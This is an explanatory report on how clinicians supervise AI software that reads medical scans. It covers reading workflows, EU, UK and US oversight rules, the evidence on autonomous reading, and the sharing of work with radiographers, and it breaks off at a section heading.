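# Clinician supervision of AI diagnostic systems: voluntary and mandated oversight

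## What does supervising an AI that reads scans involve?

Radiology diagnoses disease from images such as X-rays, ultrasound, MRI, CT scans (X-ray images that a computer assembles into slices through the body) and mammograms (breast X-rays used to screen for cancer). Medicine has adopted artificial intelligence fastest in this field. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that contain AI, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) reported that half of England's NHS trusts, which run public hospitals, had AI for chest X-rays by June 2026. The government has promised money to bring it to the rest by 2029.

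Almost all AI software that reads scans is supervised, but supervision covers very different jobs. It includes a radiologist glancing at a coloured box on a scan and disagreeing with it, and a committee reviewing six months of error reports and having the product switched off.

### What the software returns

The simplest output is a mark on the image. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes a recent example that detects and locates lung nodules (small spots that may be cancer), pneumothorax (air that has leaked around the lung) and other abnormalities. Other tools return a score, such as the probability that a head CT shows bleeding, or prioritize the queue so that a doctor sees a scan with a suspected bleed before routine ones.

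The newest tools also help write the report. a2z Radiology AI won EU certification in November 2026 for software that checks CT scans for 182 findings, assigns each a priority and supplies the material for a draft report. The software is not on sale in the United States. Aidoc (2026) has a tool, First Read, that drafts the text of chest X-ray reports, though Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) still described it as investigational at the end of November.

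An AI-drafted report is harder to supervise than a mark on a scan. A clinician can check a mark by looking at the place it points to, but checking a draft means reviewing each sentence and considering what was left out. Aidoc itself lists errors, inconsistencies and automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong) as known risks of generated reports.

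### One chest X-ray, from the machine to the signature

When a family doctor sends a patient with a stubborn cough for a chest X-ray, a radiographer (called a radiologic technologist in American hospitals) positions the patient, takes the picture and checks it. If the patient moved or the edge of a lung is missing, the radiographer takes it again. This check is the first point at which a person can prevent an AI error, because AI tools do worse on poor images. Software can also help check image quality. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents a set of automatic checks that the AIX-COVNET Collaboration built with data from 39 centres in seven countries.

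The image then goes to the hospital's picture archive, and a copy goes to the AI. Sometimes the copy never arrives, so a reader who sees no marks on the image needs to know whether the software found nothing or never ran.

If the AI finds something, the X-ray may move up the worklist. Staff can also move it by hand, for instance because the family doctor has phoned. A reader then opens the image, compares the AI's marks with what is visible, older X-rays and the reason for the referral, and writes or corrects the report. If the final reading differs from the AI's, the reader has overridden the AI. Signing the report sends it to the family doctor. A person can still correct it after that, but someone may already have acted on it.

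The person who reads a scan is often a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting images, but can also be a reporting radiographer, who takes images and is qualified to interpret some of them. NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early* quotes Cornilius Mushambi, a consultant radiographer at Kettering General Hospital in England, who says that a patient can now leave with both an X-ray and a follow-up CT "completed and reported on by a radiographer", steps that might otherwise be days apart. Nurses and medical physicists are less involved in the reading. Nurses look after patients around the examination and often act on its result. Medical physicists test the machines, the radiation dose and the image quality, work that extends fairly naturally to testing software.

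### Four ways to arrange the reading

Hospitals can put the AI at different points along this path, and the choice settles what there is for a person to supervise.

European screening programmes generally have two people read each mammogram, and the AI can act as the second reader. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a version in which the AI's reading counts only when it agrees with the first reader's; otherwise, a second person reads the images. Ng and colleagues simulated this on more than 280,000 past examinations and found that it could maintain screening performance while cutting second human readings by up to 87%. Because the simulation used old readings, it could not show whether people read less carefully when they know that software will also read the images. In another arrangement, the AI checks mammograms that two people have already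 cleared, and an arbitrator reviews any it flags. Screening sites that tried this in routine practice found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls.

Alternatively, the reader sees the AI's result before reaching a conclusion. King's College Hospital London Dubai has set up its chest X-ray and brain CT software this way, and a radiologist still interprets every examination, according to partner content in Khaleej Times, *King's College Hospital London Dubai introduces AI support for chest X-rays* (2026). Because the supervisor is also the user, correction is quick, but the AI's result may already have influenced the person checking it.

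In AI triage, the software sorts images by urgency or likelihood of disease, which decides who reads them and when. A mistake usually causes a delay, because a scan that the AI wrongly ranks as unremarkable waits longer. In one simulation in the same review, AI triage cut the average wait for a report on a pneumothorax from 80.1 minutes to 35.6, but the longest wait could grow unless the hospital added safeguards. Gains in practice may be smaller. In a real deployment for clots in the lung, the average wait fell from 59.9 minutes to 47.6.

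When an AI reads scans autonomously, no clinician reviews the individual case. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced an EU certificate for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. At least one radiologist still reads all remaining examinations. Vara calls this "autonomous triage", but the software's reading is the final one for any woman whose images it clears. The stakes are large because, by Vara's estimate, around 97% of screening mammograms are normal. The company cites its study of 461,818 women as an important part of the evidence. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the study tested a different mode of use, so it supports the autonomous one only indirectly.

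A large English trial, EDITH, is comparing some of these designs. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a plan to include nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether most mammograms need only one specialist plus AI, instead of the current two specialists. In one group the AI reportedly grades the images before the specialists see them, and in the other it checks them afterwards (unwire.hk, *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核*, 2026). A specialist will still see every scan.

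### Checking a case and watching a system

In case-level checking, a person reviews the AI's result for one patient before it takes effect. In system-level monitoring, staff track how the AI performs over many cases and can have it changed or switched off. Neither can replace the other, because a radiologist can notice that the AI has missed a bleed in one patient's scan but can't tell from a single case that the software has been missing slightly more bleeds since the hospital bought a new scanner.

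*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds a general framework for human oversight around this distinction. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task and that requires both monitoring and intervention. The framework's "real-time" layer corresponds to case-level checking and its "systemic" layer to system-level monitoring. It adds a "compliance" layer, in which regulators, accreditation bodies and compliance officers enforce the rules and can restrict the product or withdraw its certificate.

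When an AI reads scans autonomously, supervision depends almost entirely on system-level monitoring. Vara uses a monitoring program called ATMON, which tracks each site's equipment and daily performance signals and returns the site to full radiologist reading when they drift outside set limits. Vara describes this as the continuous human oversight that EU law will require, but that conclusion seems hasty. By Gaube and colleagues' definition, a program that monitors another program is a tool for oversight, and oversight still needs people who follow the signals and can act on them.

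Monitoring can also cover the clinicians who supervise the AI. Nina Kottler, a radiologist quoted by Knowable Magazine, suggests comparing how often each radiologist accepts the AI's results with how often the AI is right. If a radiologist accepts 99 results in 100 from a tool that is right 95 times in 100, at least four of the accepted results are wrong, and Kottler would talk to that radiologist.

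Gaube and colleagues describe what a supervisor needs, using the example of an AI that looks for bleeding and stroke on head CTs. The radiologist must be skilled in reading head CTs and know where this particular tool fails, for example on scans of patients who moved or have had surgery, or on scans that show harmless calcium deposits. The radiologist also needs authority to ignore, correct or override an output and to call the stroke team or the neurosurgeons. Restricting the AI to certain patients or suspending it is up to senior radiologists and safety staff, and the radiologist on shift has to report problems to them.

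Time is the easiest requirement for a hospital to leave out. The framework treats the time allotted for reviewing AI outputs as part of the design, and it lists time pressure, interruptions and heavy workload among the constraints on the radiologist in the example. The last requirement is a defined responsibility. The reporting radiologist answers for errors in individual cases, while senior radiologists and safety teams answer for patterns across cases. When the same researchers applied their template to AI in hiring, they found two official overseers, each of whom could easily have left the job to the other. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

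This is a worked example, not a trial. It gives hospitals a sensible list of things to decide in advance, but nobody has yet shown that hospitals that do so catch more errors.

### Three meanings of "voluntary or mandated"

People who argue over whether oversight should be voluntary are often arguing about different things.

Supervision may refer to whether a person must check the AI's result. The Telugu-language Sakshi's *క్యాన్సర్ను ముందే పసిగడుతున్న ఏఐ!* reported that the trust at Kettering has used AI on 62,661 chest X-rays since November 2024 and requires clinicians to examine every one and make the final decision. The check there is mandated by hospital rule, but elsewhere the duty may come from a law or a product's label.

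"Voluntary" and "mandated" may refer to whether a clinician must use the AI. In the head CT example, the radiologist may accept, ignore or override the software's output, so use is optional. But it is less optional if the AI has also sorted the worklist, because a radiologist who ignores every mark still reads the scans in the order set by the AI.

"Voluntary" and "mandated" may also refer to whether staff chose the supervising role. Natoe AI (2026), an American company whose radiologists read scans remotely, advertises jobs for radiologists who want a career built around AI-assisted reading, so anyone who applies has volunteered. A hospital radiologist whose department installs similar software takes on much the same role without applying for it. Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight must always be explicitly assigned, but an assigned role can still be voluntary, because a department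 can give it to someone who asked for it.

The same job can be partly voluntary and partly mandatory. The radiologist who volunteers to work for Natoe AI has no choice about signing, since no report leaves the company without a radiologist's signature. The radiologist in the head CT example is free to ignore the AI but still has to answer for the report. The duty to read the scan doesn't include a duty to supervise the software. If the radiologist ignores the AI, the patient still gets a full human reading, which is what the duty to sign protects, but nobody has checked the AI, and the hospital may never find out if it was wrong.

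### Counting right and wrong readings

Four main numerical measures help to assess whether any of these arrangements works. In an invented screening programme of 10,000 people, 60 have cancer, which is a realistic proportion for breast screening, where fewer than 1% of the women screened have the disease. The readers call 300 people back for more tests.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
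| Recalled | 48 | 252 | 300 |
| Not recalled | 12 | 9,688 | 9,700 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom the readers recall, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without cancer whom they do not recall, here 9,688 of 9,940, or about 97.5%. The recall rate is the share of everyone screened whom they recall, here 3%. The detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 people screened, here 4.8.

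Plain accuracy, the share of all readings that are correct, is nearly useless in screening. Software that called every image normal would be right 99.4% of the time and would find no cancers. Sensitivity is hard to measure in practice. We know about the 12 missed cancers in our example only because we invented them. In a real programme, misses come to light months or years later, when some of those people fall ill, so early results from screening trials tend to report detection and recall first.

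In the same example, an AI flags 700 of the 10,000 people screened, including 54 of the 60 with cancer. Its sensitivity is 90%, higher than the readers', but recalling everyone it flagged would mean recalling 7% of the people screened. A reader therefore reviews the 700 and dismisses 406, of whom 400 are healthy and six have cancer. This lowers the recall rate to 2.9% and brings sensitivity back to the readers' 80%. The review spares 400 healthy people a needless recall but eliminates the AI's entire gain in cancers detected.

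## When must a human check the AI's reading?

Few laws require a clinician to check an AI. Where a person must look at every scan, the requirement usually comes from an older rule about who may interpret an X-ray or a mammogram, and lawmakers wrote most of those rules without software in mind. Newer AI laws focus more on whether anyone is monitoring the software at all. The oversight duties in the most ambitious of them, the European Union's AI Act, will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

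### What the AI Act requires of makers and hospitals

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Software that reads scans is nearly always high-risk. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) explains why. EU device law sorts medical devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and an outside body must assess devices in class IIa or above before sale. Any AI device that needs this assessment is automatically high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the "provider", usually the manufacturer, and the "deployer", usually the hospital or clinic.

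Article 14 requires manufacturers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to a degree that fits its risks, its autonomy and the setting. Whoever oversees it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system.

The overseer must be *able* to do all these things, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to look at each result. This seems deliberate, because the same article does have such a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, while the Act has no equivalent for scans. Nobody may act on a biometric match until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

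Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It has to give them time to do the checking only if "support" includes time. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system endangers patients.

The hospital must also follow the manufacturer's instructions. If these require a radiologist to review every output, a hospital that skips the review breaks Article 26. But if they describe software that clears normal mammograms by itself, like Vara's, the Act does not itself require a human to check each case. The manufacturer therefore largely decides whether the check is mandatory, subject to approval by the body that certifies the product.

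### One prostate scan, two kinds of oversight

Shojaei and colleagues examine these duties for an AI that reads prostate MRI scans. When the software is highly confident that a man has no significant cancer, its output is the final diagnosis. Uncertain negatives and likely cancers go to a radiologist.

"Human oversight" of this system could mean that a radiologist confirms each finding, or that staff monitor whether the system is working, for instance by storing and reviewing its logs. If a radiologist must confirm each finding, the AI saves little work, because an expert still has to look at every scan the software was supposed to spare them. For scans the software rules out, Shojaei and colleagues therefore favour monitoring the system, provided that it excludes cancer about as reliably as expert radiologists do. Radiologists would re-read a random sample of those scans, MRI operators would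 flag poor images, and urologists and pathologists would report cancers found later. Staff could still send any case to a radiologist and record why.

That is a sensible interpretation of Article 14, but it protects individual patients less than the word "oversight" implies. Suppose the AI rules out cancer in 1,000 men and is wrong about ten of them. If radiologists re-read a random 5% of the scans, the sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of the ten. They would have to re-read about a quarter of the scans for a 95% chance of including at least one, and most of the men with missed cancers would still get an all-clear. Sampling can show over time how often the software errs, which protects future patients far better than those whose scans the AI has just cleared.

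The analysis is legal, and nobody has measured how the arrangement would work in a clinic. But it shows how much Article 14 leaves unspecified, including who should oversee the AI.

The Act does not say which profession should oversee an AI system. In *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), the European Society of Radiology calls for regulations to define the overseer's professional role for each application. The society says the overseer should be trained in the task the AI performs, so radiologists or similarly trained imaging experts would oversee software that interprets images. It adds that software for acquiring and processing images may also need a radiologist's oversight. This is more debatable, since radiographers do most of that work and the society speaks for radiologists.

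Kotter and colleagues also call for research into mental load, to find out how much one person can effectively oversee, and for regular recertification so that radiologists keep their skills. Shojaei and colleagues warn that the cheaper option of giving oversight to less experienced staff may only move the workload and create new risks.

### Who is bound, and from when

Under the original timetable, these duties would have applied to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, postpones them to 2 August 2028. The same date applies to AI in other products that already have their own EU safety law listed in Annex I of the Act. The Omnibus sets an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring software. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three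 days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Software that sorts urgent scans may be an exception, because Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients. Kotter and colleagues asked the European Commission to clarify whether this software counts as such a system. If it does, the earlier date could apply, and the Omnibus has no rule on dates for a system that falls under both annexes.

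At the end of 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind manufacturers or hospitals for medical devices. When they take effect for these devices in August 2028, some systems will be exempt. A company that has lawfully sold one copy of a system before then can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. A private clinic could buy such a system in 2031 and have no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee it. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The Act doesn't define "public authorities", but the term may include many public hospitals. AI companies often revise their products, so the exemption may matter less in practice.

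Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, so a hospital had to consider what its staff knew. The Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures to *support the development* of AI literacy. A hospital that runs a decent course has now probably done enough, even if its radiologists don't remember what it taught.

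The oversight duties could still change before 2028. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. Human oversight would be hard to drop on that ground, because Shojaei and colleagues found no specific oversight requirement in EU device law. A Commission proposal of December 2025 is a bigger threat to the duties. It would take medical devices out of the part of Annex I to which the duties apply directly, as the Omnibus has already done for machinery.

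### Radiation law already requires a reader

For X-rays, mammograms and CT scans, Europe has a stronger duty that predates the AI Act. The radiation protection directive, 2013/59/Euratom, makes a practitioner clinically responsible for every medical exposure to radiation, including for evaluating the outcome. Member states decide who qualifies as a practitioner. An EU certificate allows a company to sell autonomous software, but it doesn't release a hospital from this duty or from the rules of a national screening programme. Germany, where Vara is based, has long required two doctors to read each screening mammogram independently.

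The United Kingdom implemented the directive through its Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, which it has kept since leaving the EU. The employer, usually an NHS trust, must ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of every exposure. Under the regulations, whoever does this is an "operator", an adequately trained person whom the employer has authorised. Since software is not a person, an AI result alone does not satisfy the rule.

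The regulations don't require that person to be a radiologist. A reporting radiographer or a suitably trained emergency doctor can also evaluate an X-ray. But hospitals can easily neglect the training. In 2017 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, found that a hospital in Portsmouth had left more than 20,000 chest X-rays to doctors who often lacked the training to read them, and some patients with lung cancer suffered serious harm. The case didn't involve AI, but it shows that patients can be harmed even when a human looks at every image, if that person isn't trained to read it.

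The Kettering trust's requirement that clinicians examine each chest X-ray its AI has read therefore largely restates the law. UK guidance takes the same approach. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 guidance on deploying AI deals mostly with how a department should choose, test and monitor software that supports its readers. In early 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, conditionally recommended four AI tools for finding fractures, on the understanding that a professional would still review every image.

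Radiation law covers only imaging that uses ionising radiation. It therefore applies to an X-ray of a sprained wrist but not to an MRI scan of the prostate, an ultrasound scan or a photograph of the retina.

### American rules: the label, the mammogram and the record

The United States has no general federal law on the oversight of medical AI, but the FDA shapes that oversight through the uses it authorises. Its regulation on radiological triage software states that such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and that ordinary care remains the default for every patient. The software may change the order in which a radiologist reads scans but may not cancel a reading. Another regulation, on software that marks possible abnormalities, states that the device is not meant to replace a qualified radiologist's review.

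These rules bind the manufacturer, which may not market the software for any other use. They bind doctors much less, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. A doctor may generally use a legally sold device in ways the label doesn't mention. Other rules would restrict a hospital that used triage software in place of a radiologist, and the label could count against the hospital if a patient sued.

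Mammography has the strictest of those other rules. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, only a qualified physician may interpret a mammogram, and each report must carry that physician's name. Among other requirements, physicians must read at least 240 examinations in a six-month period before starting and at least 960 every two years afterward. The rule contains no exception for mammograms that an AI classifies as normal.

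Federal law is looser for other scans. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must have a radiologist supervise their X-ray services, but the medical staff decide which images need a radiologist's expertise. Whoever interprets an image must sign the report. Federal law limits how many cell slides a laboratory worker may screen in a day, but sets no comparable limit on AI-assisted scans.

States have begun to add their own duties. Texas SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows clinicians to use AI for diagnosis if they tell patients and review all records created with it to the state medical board's standards. It is one of the few laws that explicitly require a person to check what an AI has produced. It clearly covers a draft report, but it is less clear whether it covers a position in a worklist or a score that nobody saves.

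California's AB 3030 takes a softer approach and leaves review voluntary. When generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, the clinic must label it as AI-generated unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it.

### Where the software may work alone

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen adults with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member with brief training photographs the patient's eyes in an ordinary clinic. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs. In the 900-person trial behind the decision, run at ten primary care sites, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Michael Abràmoff, who led the study, also founded the company that makes the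 software. Scotland's diabetic eye screening has used automated grading for more than a decade to clear photographs that show no disease.

In 2021, the World Health Organization recommended that software may replace human readers when health workers use chest X-rays to screen people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. The recommendation is conditional, and the WHO rated the evidence for it as low certainty. Many places where tuberculosis is common have hardly any radiologists, so without the software, X-rays would often go unread. A positive result leads to a laboratory test, usually of sputum, before anyone diagnoses the disease.

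ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was Europe's first autonomous product for chest X-rays and received EU certification in 2022. It reports an X-ray on its own only when it classifies it as normal with high confidence, and radiologists report the rest.

In all these cases, somebody follows up a positive result with an eye examination, a sputum test or a radiologist's reading, but not a negative one, so a missed disease can stay hidden for a long time. Human readers also miss disease, so the case for autonomous reading depends on how often the software does so compared with them.

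### How good is the evidence for autonomous chest X-rays?

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues searched for studies of AI that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays and found 11 that covered multiple diseases (*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, 2026). They report a pooled sensitivity of 97.8% and specificity of 94.8%. They conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice and that legal barriers often hold it back.

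The results are encouraging but don't support such a firm conclusion. Specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 53.0% to 99.7%, so the software might send almost half of healthy people to a radiologist, or very few. If 45% of X-rays are abnormal, the pooled figures imply that the AI would wrongly clear 99 people per 10,000, with a plausible range of 40 to 234. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as low. They judge five of the 11 studies to be at high risk of bias, and only one large study took place under real-world conditions.

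That study comes from the reviewers' own Moscow centre. Its software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays and missed 290 abnormal ones. By the review's count, it raised no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal X-rays. This is hard to believe and may result from the method, since Vasilev and colleagues had to reconstruct the counts for most studies from published percentages.

The share of X-rays that the AI can take over is just as uncertain. The review gives a "weighted average" of 42.3%, but this is the unweighted average of the figures in its table, so a set of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighted by size, the average would be about 77%. A high share isn't necessarily a good result. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, the AI cleared 99.8% of them and missed a third of the abnormal ones.

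Accuracy depends on the patients as well as the software. In hospital populations, where more people are ill, the review's estimate of specificity is only 70%. I think this evidence is a good argument for trials in healthy screening populations, but a poor one for removing the human reader from a hospital's emergency X-rays.

### The New York dispute

In the spring of 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, proposed eliminating some of the readings by radiologists that the United States requires. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) quotes him telling a conference that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulation permitted it. According to Futurism, he gave the example of breast screening, where the AI would read every mammogram first and radiologists would read only those it flagged. He expected "major savings".

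Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only readings would immediately cause "patient harm and death" and that only someone with no understanding of radiology could suggest them. His claim is too sweeping, because Katz's plan keeps a radiologist for every suspicious mammogram, and the EU has certified software for much the same arrangement. In the invented screening programme described earlier, readers who saw only the flagged images found as many cancers as readers who saw them all. A trial can settle whether real readers and software would do as well.

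Katz overstated his case too. He said that AI is now "better than human beings" at spotting breast cancer, but better average detection does not show that people can safely skip the mammograms that AI clears. In American screening, usually only one person reads each mammogram, so under his plan nobody would look at most of them.

Futurism cites a Stanford study in support of the radiologists' side. In the study, general-purpose AI models described X-rays they had never received. The result is alarming, but it is weak evidence about software built to read mammograms, which works differently and goes through FDA review.

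The law currently supports Suhail's position. A manufacturer would need FDA authorisation for software that clears mammograms without a human reader, and even then the federal mammography rule would still require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram. New York's hospitals can't waive that rule.

### Voluntary standards

American law has detailed rules about who signs a mammogram report but very few about who monitors the software after a hospital installs it. Professional bodies have started to fill that gap. In June 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched ARCH-AI, a recognition scheme for departments that manage AI responsibly. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* describes it as a less formal precursor to accreditation, which the ACR could not offer until it agreed on a professional standard.

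The American College of Radiology's *first practice parameter for imaging AI* guides departments in setting up a governance group with clinical, technical and compliance leaders, listing every AI tool and version in use, testing each tool locally before deployment, and monitoring it for declining performance afterwards.

On 1 December 2026 the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation programme, which it calls the world's first for radiology facilities that use AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that it will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027. Assessors will look at governance, security, local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. They will cover AI tools that the FDA regulates and some that it does not. The programme has no results yet, and the departments that volunteer may well be those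 that already supervise their AI carefully.

Voluntary accreditation can become compulsory, as it did for mammography, though no law requires it for AI. The American College of Radiology began accrediting mammography facilities in 1987, and in 1992 Congress required all of them to be accredited.

The table sets out the main rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Duty | Who bears it | Status |
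|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Design AI so that people can oversee it (AI Act, Article 14) | Manufacturer | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028, with exemptions for older designs |
| EU | Assign competent, trained people with authority to oversee it (AI Act, Article 26) | Hospital or clinic | Same date and exemptions |
| EU | Support staff AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | Manufacturer and hospital | In force, weaker since July 2026 |
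| EU | Evaluate the outcome of each radiation exposure | Practitioner, as national law defines the role | In force through national law |
| UK | Ensure that a trained person records an evaluation of each radiation exposure | Employer | In force |
| US, federal | Market AI only for the uses that the FDA has authorised | Manufacturer | In force |
| US, federal | Have a qualified physician interpret every mammogram | Mammography facility and physician | In force |
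| Texas | Review records created with AI and tell patients about its use | Clinician | In force since September 2025 |
| California | Label AI-written clinical messages unless a professional has reviewed them | Clinic or practice | In force since January 2025 |
| US, ACR accreditation | Govern, test and monitor imaging AI | Facilities that choose to apply | Voluntary, pilot in early 2027 |
| WHO | None: software may replace human readers in tuberculosis screening from age 15 | National health programmes decide | Conditional recommendation since 2021 |

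## How do radiographers, technicians and nurses come to share the work?

Radiographers in the UK have read screening mammograms since the 1990s, long before hospitals had AI that could do it. The national breast screening programme wanted two people to read every mammogram and was short of radiologists, so it trained radiographers as readers. According to PHE Screening's government blog post *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016), the trained radiographers gave the programme the capacity to double-read mammograms and raise its upper age limit from 64 to 70.

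Consultant radiographers can also run the clinics where recalled women have further tests. The 2016 guidance let radiographers take part in arbitration, which settles cases where two readers disagree. The blog presents this work as a career path for "skilful and ambitious" radiographers, so reading mammograms seems to have been mostly a voluntary role.

### How well radiographers read mammograms

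*Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers in Double Reading Mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) compared 224 radiologists with 177 radiographers. Together they had double-read 1,404,395 mammograms in the NHS programme. *Could radiographers help with double reading of mammography?* (Allegretto, 2022) gives the main results.

| Readers | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recall rate | Share of recalls that were cancer |
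|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 7.84 | 5.0% | 17.1% |
| Radiographers | 7.53 | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| Up to 5 years' experience | 7.71 | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| More than 10 years' experience | 7.75 | 4.8% | 17.5% |

None of the differences between the professions was statistically significant. Experience mattered more, at least for false alarms. The least experienced readers recalled about ten more women in every 1,000 than the most experienced, without finding more cancers. The Radiological Society of North America, which published the study, attributed good reading to focused training, experience and regular testing "rather than simply having a medical degree".

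"No significant difference" is a weaker result than "equally good". If the gap in detection is real, a radiographer finds about three fewer cancers than a radiologist in every 10,000 women. With double reading, each reader can catch cancers the other misses. In the study, the radiographer recalled one woman with a 3-millimetre cancer that the radiologist missed.

The study therefore provides little evidence on how radiographers would do alone, and Chen and colleagues called for research on that. It also covers only radiographers who had trained as readers and whom the programme holds to the same quality standards as radiologists. Studies from before digital mammography had suggested that radiographers recalled more healthy women.

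### Japan lets each hospital decide

In Japan, the government changed the law for the whole profession, mainly to relieve overworked doctors. Since April 2024, most employed doctors have been limited to 960 hours of overtime a year. *Overview of task shifting guidelines in Japan* (Kido, Ohno and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from about ten years earlier that the country needed more than twice as many diagnostic radiologists as it had for the CT and MRI scans it was doing.

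In Japan, an amendment of May 2021 gave radiological technologists, as radiographers are known there, several tasks that had belonged to doctors or nurses. On a doctor's instructions, they may now put a line into a patient's vein and inject contrast agent, which makes blood vessels and tumours easier to see on a scan. They may also give the radioactive tracers used in diagnostic scans. Before the change, technologists could press the injector's start button and remove the needle afterwards, but in hospitals with no nurse in the scanning room, the doctor often had to put the line in.

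The law allows hospitals to reassign these tasks but doesn't require it. Technologists must complete an official course before taking on the tasks, and 25,517 people had finished its practical part by October 2024. Each hospital decides which tasks to hand over. Kido and colleagues expect staff to make that decision together and to consider each technologist's skills.

They set out seven steps for hospitals that go ahead. The department first analyses how it works now, then identifies the tasks it can delegate. Radiologists train the technologists, and the department decides how the new arrangement will run from day to day. It then writes hospital rules with the medical safety department. After that, it runs a trial and gathers feedback before adopting the change fully and continuing to improve it.

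The Japanese scheme comes closest to supervising an AI in how it handles urgent findings. A technologist who notices bleeding in the brain, for example, tells a radiologist at once, preferably in person or by phone, and notes it in the department's information system. The technologist may not diagnose the patient or write in the medical record. If nobody is reading scans that night, a radiologist must review the finding by the next morning. Technologists later compare their reports with the radiologist's reading to learn whether they were right.

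None of this involves AI, but a hospital could handle an AI's alerts in much the same way, with a technologist passing them on and a doctor deciding what they mean. It is still unclear whether the Japanese scheme works. Kido and colleagues report how many people have trained, but give no figures on errors or waiting times. They say hospitals should also check whether the technologists are now overloaded.

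### A knee X-ray in Denmark

AI can also move work between professions without a change in the law, and sometimes without a clear decision by anyone. Galsgaard and Buch, in *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, followed two hospitals in Denmark in 2022 and 2023, when only two AI tools were in full diagnostic use there. They observed staff at work 20 times and held 24 interviews with 14 people.

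At one hospital, AI software graded osteoarthritis in knee X-rays within 25 seconds. Radiographers told patients the result straight away, and anyone without osteoarthritis could have an MRI within two hours. Managers told the radiographers to rely on the software, which they understood to be as good as a senior radiologist.

This went wrong on a radiographer's first day with the software. An experienced colleague who had helped choose the software looked at the images and disagreed with its diagnosis of osteoarthritis. A senior radiologist agreed with the colleague, who sent the patient for an MRI against the protocol.

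The project team then discussed whether a person should confirm every result, which would have used up the time the software was supposed to save. A radiologist suggested training the radiographers to check the results, but withdrew the idea because it seemed illogical to ask people to trust software they constantly had to check. This is a poor reason, because two people read each mammogram in breast screening and this doesn't mean the first reader is untrustworthy.

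In the end the team kept the protocol, told staff little about the error and relied on radiologists to review the images within two to three weeks. By then the patient has heard the result and may have gone home without an MRI, so the review can correct the record but isn't case-level checking.

The radiographers began to check anyway. One took "an extra look at the X-rays", compared them with the software's written explanation and asked a senior colleague about any serious disagreement. The radiographer enjoyed learning to do this, but it took extra time and was not officially part of the job. A manager said that radiographers decide what to do next but "do not make the assessment" of the images. Someone who has to explain a diagnosis to a patient probably cannot keep these two tasks separate.

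The colleague who had caught the error was right to step in, but later regretted it and wished they had waited to see how the software did next time. They worried that intervening had put the project and its savings at risk.

### When the AI takes the second reader's place

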